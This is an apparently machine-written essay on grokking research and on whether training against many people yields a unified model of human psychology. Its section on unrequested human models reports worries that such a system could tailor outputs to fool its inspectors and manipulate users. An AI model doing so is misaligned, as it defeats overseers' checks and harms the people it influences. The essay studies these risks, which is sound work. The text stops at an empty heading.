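# Grokking as Evidence That Optimization Against Many People Yields a Unified Model of Human Psychology

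## The argument from grokking to a model of the human mind

Grokking is a jump in a neural network's accuracy on unseen data that comes long after the network has fitted its training data. In small laboratory cases, the jump marks a switch from storing answers one by one to computing them with a compact general rule. This suggests that a system trained for long enough on the responses of many people might go through the same change and end up containing a working model of human psychology that nobody designed.

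Systems of roughly this kind already exist. The social network X ranks the posts in its "For You" feed with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. When X published the code in January 2026, the marketing news site PPC Land reported that the company had removed every hand-engineered feature and most of the rules of thumb. The network uses what a user has liked, answered and shared to estimate how likely that user is to engage with each new post. Nobody gave it a theory of why people share things, and the published code does not reveal what it has learned. Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, called the release less transparent than one might assume. Earlier versions openly showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, whereas a trained network now controls the selection.

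After long training, such a network could hold a lookup solution, a record of who liked what, which would reproduce the past perfectly but be useless on new posts. It could instead hold a patchwork of tricks, which are rules that work on many cases or many people without representing why they work. For example, posts that accuse a rival group get shares, and people who click on one baby photograph click on the next. Or it could hold a unified psychology, a single internal model of beliefs, desires and biases from which the network derives people's responses in many situations.

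Suppose Anna regularly shares accusations against a politician she dislikes, then learns that the latest one is a hoax. A network that relies on a patchwork of shortcuts, such as predicting what she shares from its topic, still predicts that she will share it. A network that represents what Anna believes, and how much she would hate to look foolish in front of her friends, predicts that she will hold back. Because her belief has changed, this network also revises its prediction of whether she will trust that source next week. On an ordinary day, though, both networks may predict Anna's behavior equally well, so accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish them.

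### Memorization, compression and the cost of describing people

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly measures the network's error (the loss) on a set of examples (the training data) and nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers hold back other examples as test data. A network that does well on the training data but badly on the test data has memorized the training examples.

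Regularization is any pressure during training against needlessly elaborate solutions. A common form is weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero. In one standard version, training minimizes

loss on the training data + λ × (sum of the squared parameters),

where λ sets how heavily size counts. A network that already answers every training example correctly can still lower the second term, so training can go on changing it. What changes is its mix of circuits, a circuit being a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. One circuit may store a single answer while another does addition, and both can contribute to the same output.

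Compressing data means finding a shorter description of it. For example, a one-line rule can replace a list of the first thousand square numbers. The description length of some data is the number of bits needed to state both a model and the data that the model fails to predict.

The same calculation applies to people. Imagine a million people who each answer the same thousand yes-or-no questions. A lookup table of their answers takes a billion bits. Suppose a model of psychology takes ten million bits to state and needs another hundred bits per person, for temperament, opinions and so on, to predict every answer correctly. The total is 110 million bits, far less than the lookup table. A patchwork of tricks might take only five million bits to state but two hundred bits per person to record which tricks apply to whom, for a total of 205 million. But if the patchwork also needed only a hundred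 bits per person, its total would be 105 million, less than the model's. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

### The argument in four steps

Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported grokking in January 2022. They trained small transformers on tables of clock arithmetic, such as modular division, and withheld part of each table. The networks soon answered the training entries almost perfectly but did badly on the rest. Power and colleagues kept training, and much later accuracy on the withheld entries rose sharply. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, studied a network that had grokked modular addition and found that it added using a discrete Fourier transform, which works by combining waves. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) attributes the delay to networks learning some patterns faster than others, with grokking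 appearing when the slowly learned patterns are the ones that hold on new data.

The route from there to human psychology runs like this:

1. Under regularization, networks that have memorized their training data go on to replace the memorized solution with a more compact one.
2. When the data come from many people in many situations, separate answers or separate tricks for each of them become costly.
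3. The compact description of all those people is a psychology that they share.
4. So strong enough optimization against many people will find that shared psychology.

No single source makes the whole argument, and the several authors who supplied its parts mostly had other purposes. Experiments on networks can test step 1, but no experiment on arithmetic bears on step 3, which is a claim about people. There is also a gap between the first step and the last, because the arithmetic networks moved from a lookup solution to a general mechanism. With people, the serious alternative to a unified model is the patchwork of tricks, which is already compressed and already works on new cases.

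In *Hypothesis*, Pope (2022) made the most direct case for the first two steps, proposing a reason why gradient descent would favour general circuits. Each training example pushes the network towards circuits that do well on that example. A circuit that serves many examples is strengthened by all of them, whereas one that serves a single example is strengthened only when that example comes up, and the updates for all the others wear it down in between.

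In Pope's example, a transformer can store two input-output pairs in two separate attention heads (components that pick out relevant parts of the input) or in one head that responds to either input. Both arrangements only memorize the pairs and would fail on test data, but the single head is reinforced twice as often as each of the separate heads. Pope supposes that circuits keep merging in this way until one can fit more examples only by modeling the process that generated them. By the same argument, millions of users would reinforce a circuit for embarrassment, but only one user would reinforce a circuit for that user's fondness for a particular brand of tractor.

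Pope had not tested this, but a closely related idea had already been published with some experimental support. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) argued that similar examples produce similar updates, which add up where they agree, so training favours changes that help many examples at once. *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* (Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues, 2026) proposes much the same mechanism for large language models. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead emphasises scarcity, and compares the process to "intelligence from starvation" in evolution, where limited resources lead to more efficient solutions.

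One objection is that, according to *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), the intuition about shared updates holds only at the very start of training, while the network still gets most examples wrong. Once it handles the regular cases, a small set of difficult ones strongly influences the updates. In a feed, the difficult cases would presumably be unusual people and odd occasions, so late training might go largely into learning exceptions, which is nearly the opposite of what the argument requires.

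Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different doubt in a reply to Pope. Shah thought that shallow circuits probably combine into more general ones in most networks, and that this produces smooth improvement. Grokking would then be an exception that occurs when there is no useful partial solution between memorizing and the true algorithm. Arithmetic may well be like that, but human behaviour has many useful partial rules. For example, "people return favours" is often wrong but still very useful. If Shah is right, we shouldn't expect a sudden jump in a system that trains on people, although gradual merging could still produce a unified model of human psychology.

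A thought experiment from 2022 describes how a network could move from memorizing to generalizing in astronomy. The network is trained on the night sky as seen from planets in ten thousand star systems, with a thousand years of observations from each. It has to predict the next decade of sky from the previous one, and it gets a small bonus for simplicity. At first it memorizes. It identifies the star system and reproduces the stored history, including the shape of the backward loop that Venus makes about every eighteen months. Then a circuit for epicycles forms (circles riding on circles, as in ancient astronomy), and a little trigonometry with stored settings replaces the stored shapes. Later, a circuit for Kepler's laws of planetary motion forms. The network then no longer needs to identify the system, because it can calculate the rest from one decade of sky, and it can make predictions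 for star systems that weren't in its training data.

The argument about psychology is the same story with a person in place of each star system. The epicycle stage is the interesting one, because epicycles compress a great deal and predict well without representing why the planets move as they do, and a network could keep using them for a long time. The story also relies on there being laws of planetary motion to find. Researchers have since trained networks on orbits to see whether the networks come to represent such a law internally, but there are no known laws of human psychology comparable to Kepler's to check a network against.

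Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, came closest to defending step 3 in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) well enough means understanding the reality that produced it. That reality includes people with thoughts, feelings and ideas, and he said a network could deduce all of these from prediction alone. He suggested it might even extrapolate to a person wiser than anyone in the data.

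The argument rests on a theory of compression. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* summarizes a talk at Berkeley in which Sutskever considered a program that compresses two data sets together. If the data sets share structure, a good compressor will find and use it. The ideal compressor corresponds to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, and Sutskever argued that large networks approximate this ideal. If each data set is one person's behaviour, the compressor will find whatever the people have in common. But the argument depends heavily on how close the approximation is. No general method computes the shortest program, and a network may predict text very well by everyday standards while still being some way from the ideal.

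Sutskever has since sounded more reserved. When Patel interviewed him again in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for ten thousand hours and memorizes every technique; the other practises for a hundred, also does very well, and has the better career. Models, he said, resemble the first student, only more so. That student has learned an excellent patchwork of tricks. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that current methods will keep improving but that something important will still be missing. The two interviews are just about compatible, because in 2023 he was describing what good enough prediction would require, and in 2025 he was describing what existing training achieves.

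### Why an unrequested model of people would matter

Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), urged AI safety researchers to put more work into systems that do not model humans. Their main example is an advanced AI that designs a city's transit network, and the design looks good to the people who inspect it. If the system knows about transit and nothing about people, their approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, it may have fitted the design to the inspectors, and their inspection is no longer an independent check. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a pupil who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes the pupil's marks a less and less reliable measure of what they know.

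They also worry that a good psychological model helps a system find the mistakes its overseers will make, which puts modelling people "very close" to manipulating them, and that a bug is more dangerous in a system that knows what people care about. A flipped sign that would only waste some computing time in an objective about puzzles would be a catastrophe in one about human welfare.

Their remedy assumes that designers can choose whether a system models people. Kumar and Garrabrant recognized that this is difficult, since even abstract puzzles carry traces of the people who set them. They suggested steering research away from systems that would develop human models "by default", and thought that training in a computer-generated virtual world would be safer in this respect than training on human text and video. If the argument from grokking is sound, their problem is much worse, because a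 feed, or a chatbot that trains on approval, would develop a model of people even if its designers left one out.

In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, a conversation published by Bensinger (2021), Garrabrant restated the worry in terms of oversight. An inspector who looks inside a system might learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. Garrabrant thought it much harder to tell whether a system models people to help them or to manipulate them, and he saw little hope of doing so. Shah held that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. During the conversation he came to accept that human feedback on a system's reasoning, as opposed to its results, brings in extra information about humans. Using figures he admitted to making up, he put the increase at tenfold for a physics system and one per cent for a sales system, which would already contain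 a lot of such information. Shah still thought human oversight was the better bet, and doubted that anyone could get far without human models. A social media feed is closer to his sales system than to his physics system.

A patchwork of tricks can still do harm. In a talk reported in Computing's *Social media*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that feed algorithms "don't even know that humans exist or have minds." He thinks they manipulate people all the same, and that more sophisticated ones could do it far more effectively. A unified psychology would work on a wider range of people. Tricks for getting clicks from teenagers at midnight are of little use against a safety auditor, but a general model of human belief and desire would apply to the auditor too.

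### Two other expectations

Perhaps the tricks stay. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* (2023) describes gradient descent as a greedy search that takes whatever easy improvement is nearest. It will more readily find two small circuits that each help on their own than one elegant circuit that helps only when complete. Suppose every parameter has two settings. Guessing ten of them correctly takes about a thousand tries, and doing that twice takes about two thousand, but guessing twenty at once takes about a million. A deep model of psychology whose parts are useless until they all work together would be like the twenty-parameter guess, but with far more parameters.

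The researchers also found that a network can learn redundant solutions. They trained one on images that combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, either of which was enough to give the label, and it learned to use both at comparable rates. This is less surprising because a second method can lower the loss even when the first is good. If each method identifies 90 per cent of the images with certainty and fails independently of the other, a network with both has to guess on only 1 per cent of images, instead of 10. So the pressure for low loss that is supposed to drive a network towards one psychology may also lead it to accumulate separate tricks.

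*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* reports some evidence on the other side. In a network that learned modular addition, circuits often formed in pairs or triples, which would be unlikely under a purely greedy search. The researchers also acknowledge that stacking easy pieces for long enough may approach human levels of depth.

A reader of Pope's post made a related point with an analogy to metals. A single crystal would have lower energy, but many metals never form one, even over geological time, because the energy barrier is too high. The barrier to removing a trick that still contributes to the right answer may likewise be too high. Pope replied that a large network has so many parameters that it can nearly always turn one circuit down while turning another up. That sounds right when the better circuit already exists in rough form, but it doesn't explain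 how the rough form develops.

The remaining possibility is a shared core plus many stored facts about individuals. The arithmetic about a million people implies something like this, even with assumptions that favour a unified psychology, because 100 million of the 110 million bits were used for facts about individuals. No theory of the mind can replace facts such as a person's mother tongue, grudges, job and children. The dispute is then about how much of the prediction depends on the core. The core might be a full account of belief and desire, or something as simple as the assumption that people like approval, supplemented by many tricks.

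Pope suggested deleting the most influential neurons at successive points in training and measuring how much of the network's ability is lost, which could help show what kind of solution it has learned. In a lookup solution, the damage should be limited to a few stored answers, and in a patchwork, to the cases that one trick covered. If the network relies mostly on a shared core, predictions about nearly everyone should get worse at once.

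## How a small network moves from a lookup table to an algorithm

Deleting neurons, as Pope suggested, is a rough way to find out what kind of solution a network has learned. A much finer method works for clock arithmetic, because mathematicians understand the task completely and can compare a trained network with it number by number. In clock arithmetic, numbers wrap round when they reach a fixed size, called the modulus, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock.

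### A million steps of division

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the 9,312 entries in the table for division modulo 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so its input didn't indicate that 5 comes after 4, or even that the symbols were numbers. It could learn about a symbol only from the equations that contained it.

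Within 1,000 training steps (each step updates the parameters once), the network got nearly all the training equations right. After 100,000 steps it still showed almost no ability on the other half of the table, and it needed close to a million steps to get that half right too.

Delays like this were typical when the training set was barely large enough to work. With more data, accuracy on the two halves rose more nearly together. Power and colleagues also used a table of permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. When they trained on 25 to 30 per cent of that table, cutting the data by one per cent lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 per cent. Weight decay helped most. With it, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other methods they tried.

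### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out in detail what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network adds two numbers, a and b, like this:

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle, storing cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a, and the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the frequency k is the number of times that the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The network uses several circles at once, each with its own k.
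2. It combines the two points using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). This gives the point for a + b.
3. For every candidate answer c, it calculates cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up these scores over all the circles. The waves peak together at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

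A modulus of 5 is small enough to do by hand. Take 3 + 4, which is 7, or 2 after wrapping round. At frequency 1, each unit is a turn of 72°, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59 for the sum, which is the point at 144°, exactly where 2 sits. At frequency 2, each unit is a turn of 144°. The scores for the five candidates are:

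| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would leave almost no margin for error, because two wrong answers would score 0.998 and the right one would score 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number just above it scores about −2.

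A formula can match a network's outputs without describing how the network produces them, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five cut the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output had been slightly hurting performance.

The algorithm is also very compact. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) supplied the circle themselves and found that five neurons with 20 parameters in total could then add perfectly modulo 67. A network with 3,216 parameters learned the same algorithm, using several frequencies, without being given the circle.

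### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Once they knew the finished algorithm, Nanda and colleagues measured how much of it was present at each point in training. Their "restricted loss" is the network's loss when they keep only the five important frequencies in its output. It falls as the general circuit becomes able to solve the task alone. Their "excluded loss" is the loss on the training data when they remove only those frequencies. Stored answers are spread over all frequencies, so the removal barely affects them, and a high excluded loss means the network has come to depend on rotation.

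These measures divide training into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

- **Memorization (up to epoch 1,400).** Training loss and excluded loss fall together. The network is fitting its training equations without the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Training loss and test loss stay flat, so from outside nothing seems to happen. But excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, which means that the network increasingly uses rotation even for equations that it has already memorized. Its parameters shrink overall.
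- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** Weight decay removes the stored answers, which the network no longer needs. The parameters shrink sharply and test loss suddenly drops.

The general circuit grows for thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumps. During that time the lookup table still contributes to every output, and on unseen equations it adds only noise.

Gradual growth can produce a sudden jump in accuracy because accuracy depends only on which candidate scores highest. The right answer's score can rise steadily without changing accuracy as long as another candidate still scores higher. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* that if the right answer becomes the top-scoring candidate on many withheld equations at about the same time, accuracy jumps.

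Pearce and colleagues observed the same thing in a simpler task, where the change can be seen directly in the parameters. They trained a network to classify strings of thirty ones and zeros by whether the first three digits contained an odd number of ones. While memorizing, the network used all thirty digits. Most of its parameters then moved smoothly towards the general solution, and test accuracy rose sharply when weight decay removed the last connections to the 27 irrelevant digits. Training loss rose slightly just before this, because shrinking the parameters made the network fit the training data a little less closely.

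The method has a serious limitation when applied to models of people. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely in grokking, but they usually derive the measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nobody has a complete account of human psychology from which to derive equivalent measures for a social media feed.

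### What drives each phase

Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or some other regularization, yet the million-step run at OpenAI grokked without weight decay. One proposed explanation is that instabilities in the training method can act as a hidden form of regularization. Weight decay is probably not the only cause of grokking, though it is the best understood.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a competition between the pressure to fit the data and weight decay. The network had 512 neurons and was trained on addition modulo 23. At first the pressure to fit dominates, the parameters grow and the network memorizes the training data. Then both forces matter. The strongest frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay prunes the others, and test loss falls sharply. From about step 10,000,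 weight decay dominates and slowly brings test accuracy close to perfect.

Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies. A frequency grows faster if it is already large and if the neuron's input and output waves line up well, so a small initial advantage compounds until one frequency dominates. This competition begins while the network is still memorizing, so the general solution develops out of the same neurons that hold the memorized one, and the two are less separate than "lookup table" and "algorithm" suggest. Even at the end of training, no single neuron can add. Each neuron's output favors the right answer but is noisy, and the noise cancels when the network sums the outputs.

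The order of the phases is better established than the boundaries between them. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the parameters shrank while the general circuit formed, and test loss dropped only during the cleanup phase. A second group, He and colleagues, found that the parameters were still growing while test loss fell. The two groups used different architectures, moduli and fractions of the data for training, and any of these might explain the different results.

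Weight decay favors smaller parameters and, according to Pracher and colleagues, also keeps the network's outputs slightly short of their targets. The shortfall is proportionally greatest for patterns that the network currently represents poorly, and this leftover error drives it to represent those patterns better. Their theory predicts that doubling either the learning rate (the size of each update) or the weight decay will roughly halve the delay. Results from an 84-by-90 grid of training settings matched this prediction within limits, since very strong decay prevents the network from learning anything. The timing can't confirm the whole theory, though, because much simpler models whose features never change show the same relationship.

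One can also predict from the data that the network will settle on waves. If the first number stays fixed, changing the second shifts the answers round the circle, and waves are the patterns that keep their form under every such shift. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives from this that early training acts on each frequency almost independently. Weight decay then sets a threshold for growth. Neurons that grow fast enough develop a dominant frequency, and the rest shrink to zero. In the paper's experiments, a network with no weight decay got every withheld equation wrong, one with a decay of 0.0001 got almost all of them right, and one with a decay of 0.001 failed to learn.

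Here the form of the solution comes from a symmetry in the task. Step 3 of the argument holds only if human responses have some comparable regularity.

### Different algorithms for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many networks on addition modulo 59 and found that rotation, which they call the Clock algorithm, was only one of the solutions. In the Pizza algorithm, the network again places both numbers on a circle, but takes the point halfway between them. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the slice of the pizza that the midpoint falls in.

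The midpoint method fails when the two numbers sit opposite each other on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different sums, but both midpoints are at the centre. The networks get round this by using several circles on which different pairs are opposite. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 per cent. The network follows the same procedure on each differently wound circle, so the parts share a mechanism, even though the way they cover for each other's failures looks a bit like a patchwork of tricks.

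Small changes in design determined which algorithm appeared. Networks that relied strongly on attention tended to learn the Clock, while wider networks and those with weaker attention tended to learn the Pizza. Many learned neither. Only about 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles by the researchers' strict criterion, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers.

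The number of distinct solutions depends partly on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of one abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. In both kinds of network, each group of neurons responds to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together single out one answer. Two models of people could likewise have the same general account of beliefs and desires but calculate them quite differently.

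Researchers have also disagreed about what a single kind of network does. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that had learned to combine permutations of five or six objects. It found neurons that detect whether the result belongs to a particular set, such as all the orderings with object 5 in first place. Combining enough of these memberships identifies the result. Chughtai and colleagues had earlier studied the same setup and described a different algorithm, which represents permutations as matrices. Stander and colleagues needed a great deal of work to establish why the two accounts differed, and concluded that it is very hard to be confident about what a network is doing, even in a setting this simple. Later work has reconciled the two descriptions.

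All the networks that Stander and colleagues trained also devoted at least two neurons to whether the result takes an even or an odd number of swaps. This rules out half the candidates but cannot identify the answer on its own. The partial rule survived in networks with perfect accuracy, which slightly supports the expectation that tricks persist.

However, networks with different circuits may end up with representations in the same region. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used the table for permutations of five objects to calculate, before any training, where a network's internal representations should end up. They found a 16-dimensional region of a 120-dimensional space, unique except for a tie between two candidates. In normal training, every network memorized its data by step 390, but the median network generalized at step 64,050. When Jeong and colleagues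 confined the representations to the right region from the start, the median fell to 150 steps. When they kept the representations out of that region, the network never generalized. In normal training, the representations moved towards the region long before test accuracy rose.

This is the strongest evidence that a task can determine what a network learns, but the calculation requires the complete multiplication table and its symmetries.

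### Steering the outcome with the learning rule

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on one task, addition modulo 31, using different learning rules. A learning rule determines how errors in the output change each neuron. All the networks fitted the training equations, but some never learned to solve the equations withheld from training. Feedback alignment, for example, sends error signals back through fixed random connections instead of the network's own. After 15,000 epochs, networks trained with it still solved almost none of the withheld equations.

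All the rules that led to grokking produced the same wave-based algorithm, but they spread it over different numbers of neurons. Under a standard rule, the algorithm effectively occupied 154 of the 256 neurons in the measured layer. When every neuron received an equally strong learning signal, it occupied 254. Accuracy on withheld equations was similar, at 99.8 and 97.6 per cent.

The concentrated network learned a new task, subtraction, in 640 epochs, largely by recruiting its nearly unused neurons. The spread-out network took 1,540, which was no faster than starting from scratch, but it withstood damage better. When Sager and colleagues repeatedly deleted the neuron whose loss did the most harm, accuracy fell below half after 23 deletions in the concentrated network and 61 in the spread-out one.

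That complicates Pope's deletion test, because how well a network works after deletions depends on both its learning rule and the kind of solution it has learned.

Step 1 of the argument, that networks replace memorized answers with something more compact, is true only under certain conditions. Pearce and colleagues found that too little weight decay leaves a network memorizing, while more can take it straight to the general solution. One small network they trained without weight decay began to generalize, then went back to memorizing.

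### An exact rule and a complete table

Experiments on modular arithmetic show that a network can replace a lookup table with a general mechanism without anyone programming the change. Researchers can watch this happen, and because there are only a few thousand possible inputs, they can check the result on all of them. They can't check a model of human psychology this way, because nobody can list every person and every situation.

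The withheld equations also contain only familiar symbols, because each of the 97 numbers appears many times in the half of the division table used for training. The test only pairs them in new ways. This is like predicting how a long-standing user will react to a post that many other users have already seen. A new user would be like a 98th symbol, about which the network has no information.

These tables also contain no noise, because the same equation always has the same answer. Anna, however, might share a post on Monday and ignore a nearly identical one on Tuesday. A network that fits her past behaviour perfectly has also memorized the effects of her passing moods and of chance, which no general rule could reproduce.

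Networks can fail to grok even an exact, noiseless rule. Power and colleagues trained networks on the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. The networks memorized their training entries but never learned to fill in the rest of the table within the training time allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of it. They did learn another operation that seems less tidy, dividing when the second number is odd and subtracting when it is even. A rule that is short to write down is evidently not always easy for a network to find, so a correct theory of psychology could also be hard to find, even if it is short.

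## Why the general solution can be cheaper, and when it is not

A network that has memorized its training data already gets every training answer right, so training accuracy alone can't explain why it goes on to change. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the network changes because a general mechanism can give equally confident answers with smaller parameters. This is a good explanation of why a general mechanism would replace memorized answers. Whether it also explains why one would replace a patchwork of tricks is a separate question, and a more important one when the network is modeling people.

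### Circuit efficiency

The arithmetic networks give every candidate answer a score and turn the scores into probabilities. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, falls as the probability of the right answer rises. A network that is right every time can therefore still reduce its error by giving the right answers higher probabilities. With two candidates, the right answer has a probability of 88 per cent if its score is 2 points higher than the other's, and 98 per cent if it is 4 points higher. Larger parameters usually widen this gap, so reducing cross-entropy tends to make the parameters larger.

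Weight decay pushes the parameters toward zero by penalizing the sum of their squares. Training settles where this pressure balances the pressure to make them larger. Suppose two circuits both answer all the training examples correctly, but one needs smaller parameters to give the correct answer the same lead over the others. Training can strengthen this more efficient circuit and weaken the other, which lowers the penalty without changing the answers.

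On this account, three conditions are enough for grokking:

1. The task allows both a general circuit and a memorizing circuit. Both do well on the training data, but only the general one does well on new data.
2. The general circuit is more efficient.
3. The general circuit is slower to learn.

Varma and colleagues checked this with a simulation of two fixed answer tables. One was right about everything, while the other was right about the training examples and confidently wrong about the rest. Gradient descent could change only how much weight each table had in the final answer. When the right table was more efficient but slower to learn, its weight started to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and it then displaced the other table, so test loss fell late. When it was less efficient, its weight never grew. When both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell immediately. These conditions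 were built into the simulation, so it can't show whether real networks meet them.

It is less clear why the general circuit would be slower to form. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, Varma suggested that each memorized answer is useful by itself, whereas a general circuit needs several parts that work together. If the circuit's output is the product of two small parameters, increasing either one has little effect until the other has grown.

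The more efficient circuit does not always take over completely. In a simple network with κ layers, doubling every parameter multiplies the outputs by 2 to the power κ. Varma and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of competing circuits, that if κ is 2 or more, the loss is lowest when only the most efficient circuit contributes to the output. If κ is below 2, every circuit contributes. Their simulation set κ to 1.2 and gave the memorizing table twice the parameter norm of the general one (the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters). The formula gives the general table eight times as much weight, so the memorized answers still get a ninth of the total. An efficient general model of human psychology might likewise leave some tricks in place.

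### The critical dataset size

Suppose a network has settled on a solution, and someone adds one more training example. If the solution already predicts the new example, the network doesn't have to change and stays as efficient as before. Otherwise it has to change, and it is unlikely to become more efficient, because training should already have favoured any more efficient way to answer the old examples equally well.

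A lookup solution fails on nearly every new example and has to be extended, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. A general mechanism handles new examples unchanged, so its efficiency stays the same. With only four or five examples, the lookup is surely more efficient. At some larger dataset size, the two should be equally efficient, and Varma and colleagues call this the critical dataset size.

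The simplest version assumes that weight decay gives a lookup a penalty of c for each example and a general mechanism a fixed penalty of G, regardless of the number of examples. With D examples the lookup's penalty is cD, so the critical size is G/c. Real penalties may not grow linearly, but in this version stronger weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so it should speed up the switch to the general mechanism without changing the critical size. If the whole domain has fewer than G/c possible examples, the general mechanism always has the larger penalty, even with complete data.

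### Training a network back into memorization

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible examples. To measure how large a network's parameters must be to memorize, they trained networks on random answers, which have no rule to find. They studied the general mechanism in networks trained on large datasets, after checking that over 95 per cent of the size of the scores came from the trigonometric algorithm. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger parameters to reach the same scores, and the general ones did not. Results varied a lot between runs, though, and the most efficient memorizing networks beat the general ones.

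In a more surprising test, Varma and colleagues reversed grokking. They trained networks on the full addition table until they were perfect, then continued training on a small part of it. The networks already answered every example in that part correctly, but when the part was small enough, accuracy on the rest of the table fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. The drop was sharp and came at the same dataset size regardless of the strength of the weight decay, as the theory had predicted. They call this "ungrokking" and found it in many other arithmetic and permutation tasks.

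Ungrokking counts against some rival explanations. Varma pointed out on AXRP that if grokking only required finding the right internal representation, a network that had found it should have kept it.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so the theory allows, but doesn't require, a network to end up with a mixture of them. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples each, and at least 6 settled at middling accuracy, which they call "semi-grokking". Others stayed at an intermediate level for a long time before improving. One network trained on 1,532 examples stayed at about 55 per cent accuracy for ten million epochs, then rose to 100 per cent. Six runs in a range chosen to produce the effect are thin evidence, but the long plateaus suggest that networks can move between general circuits of different quality.

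The critical size also depends on where a network starts. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached roughly 70 per cent accuracy. Networks that had already grokked, and then continued training on a subset of the data, ended at the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept. A network seems to need less data to keep a general mechanism than to find one.

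Suppose a company trains a system on millions of users and then continues training it for a long time on the reactions of a few hundred testers. A record of what these testers like may then be more efficient than a general psychology, and could replace it. The system would still predict the testers perfectly, so a company that checked only their reactions would not notice the loss. A short period of extra training might end well before this happened. Varma also recalled that ungrokking takes longer when weight decay is weaker, although the paper doesn't report that result.

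Distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher network's answer probabilities, can help to pass on the general solution or preserve it. *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) used a teacher that had grokked arithmetic modulo 113 to train a student on the same operation modulo 107, with only 20 per cent of the table. The student generalized quickly with the teacher, but without it had still not generalized after 30,000 iterations. In another experiment, a network that moved from the first modulus to the second quickly forgot the first, unless the new training included distillation. So a system that sees only a few people could still acquire a general psychology from a model that already has one.

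### Compression measured directly

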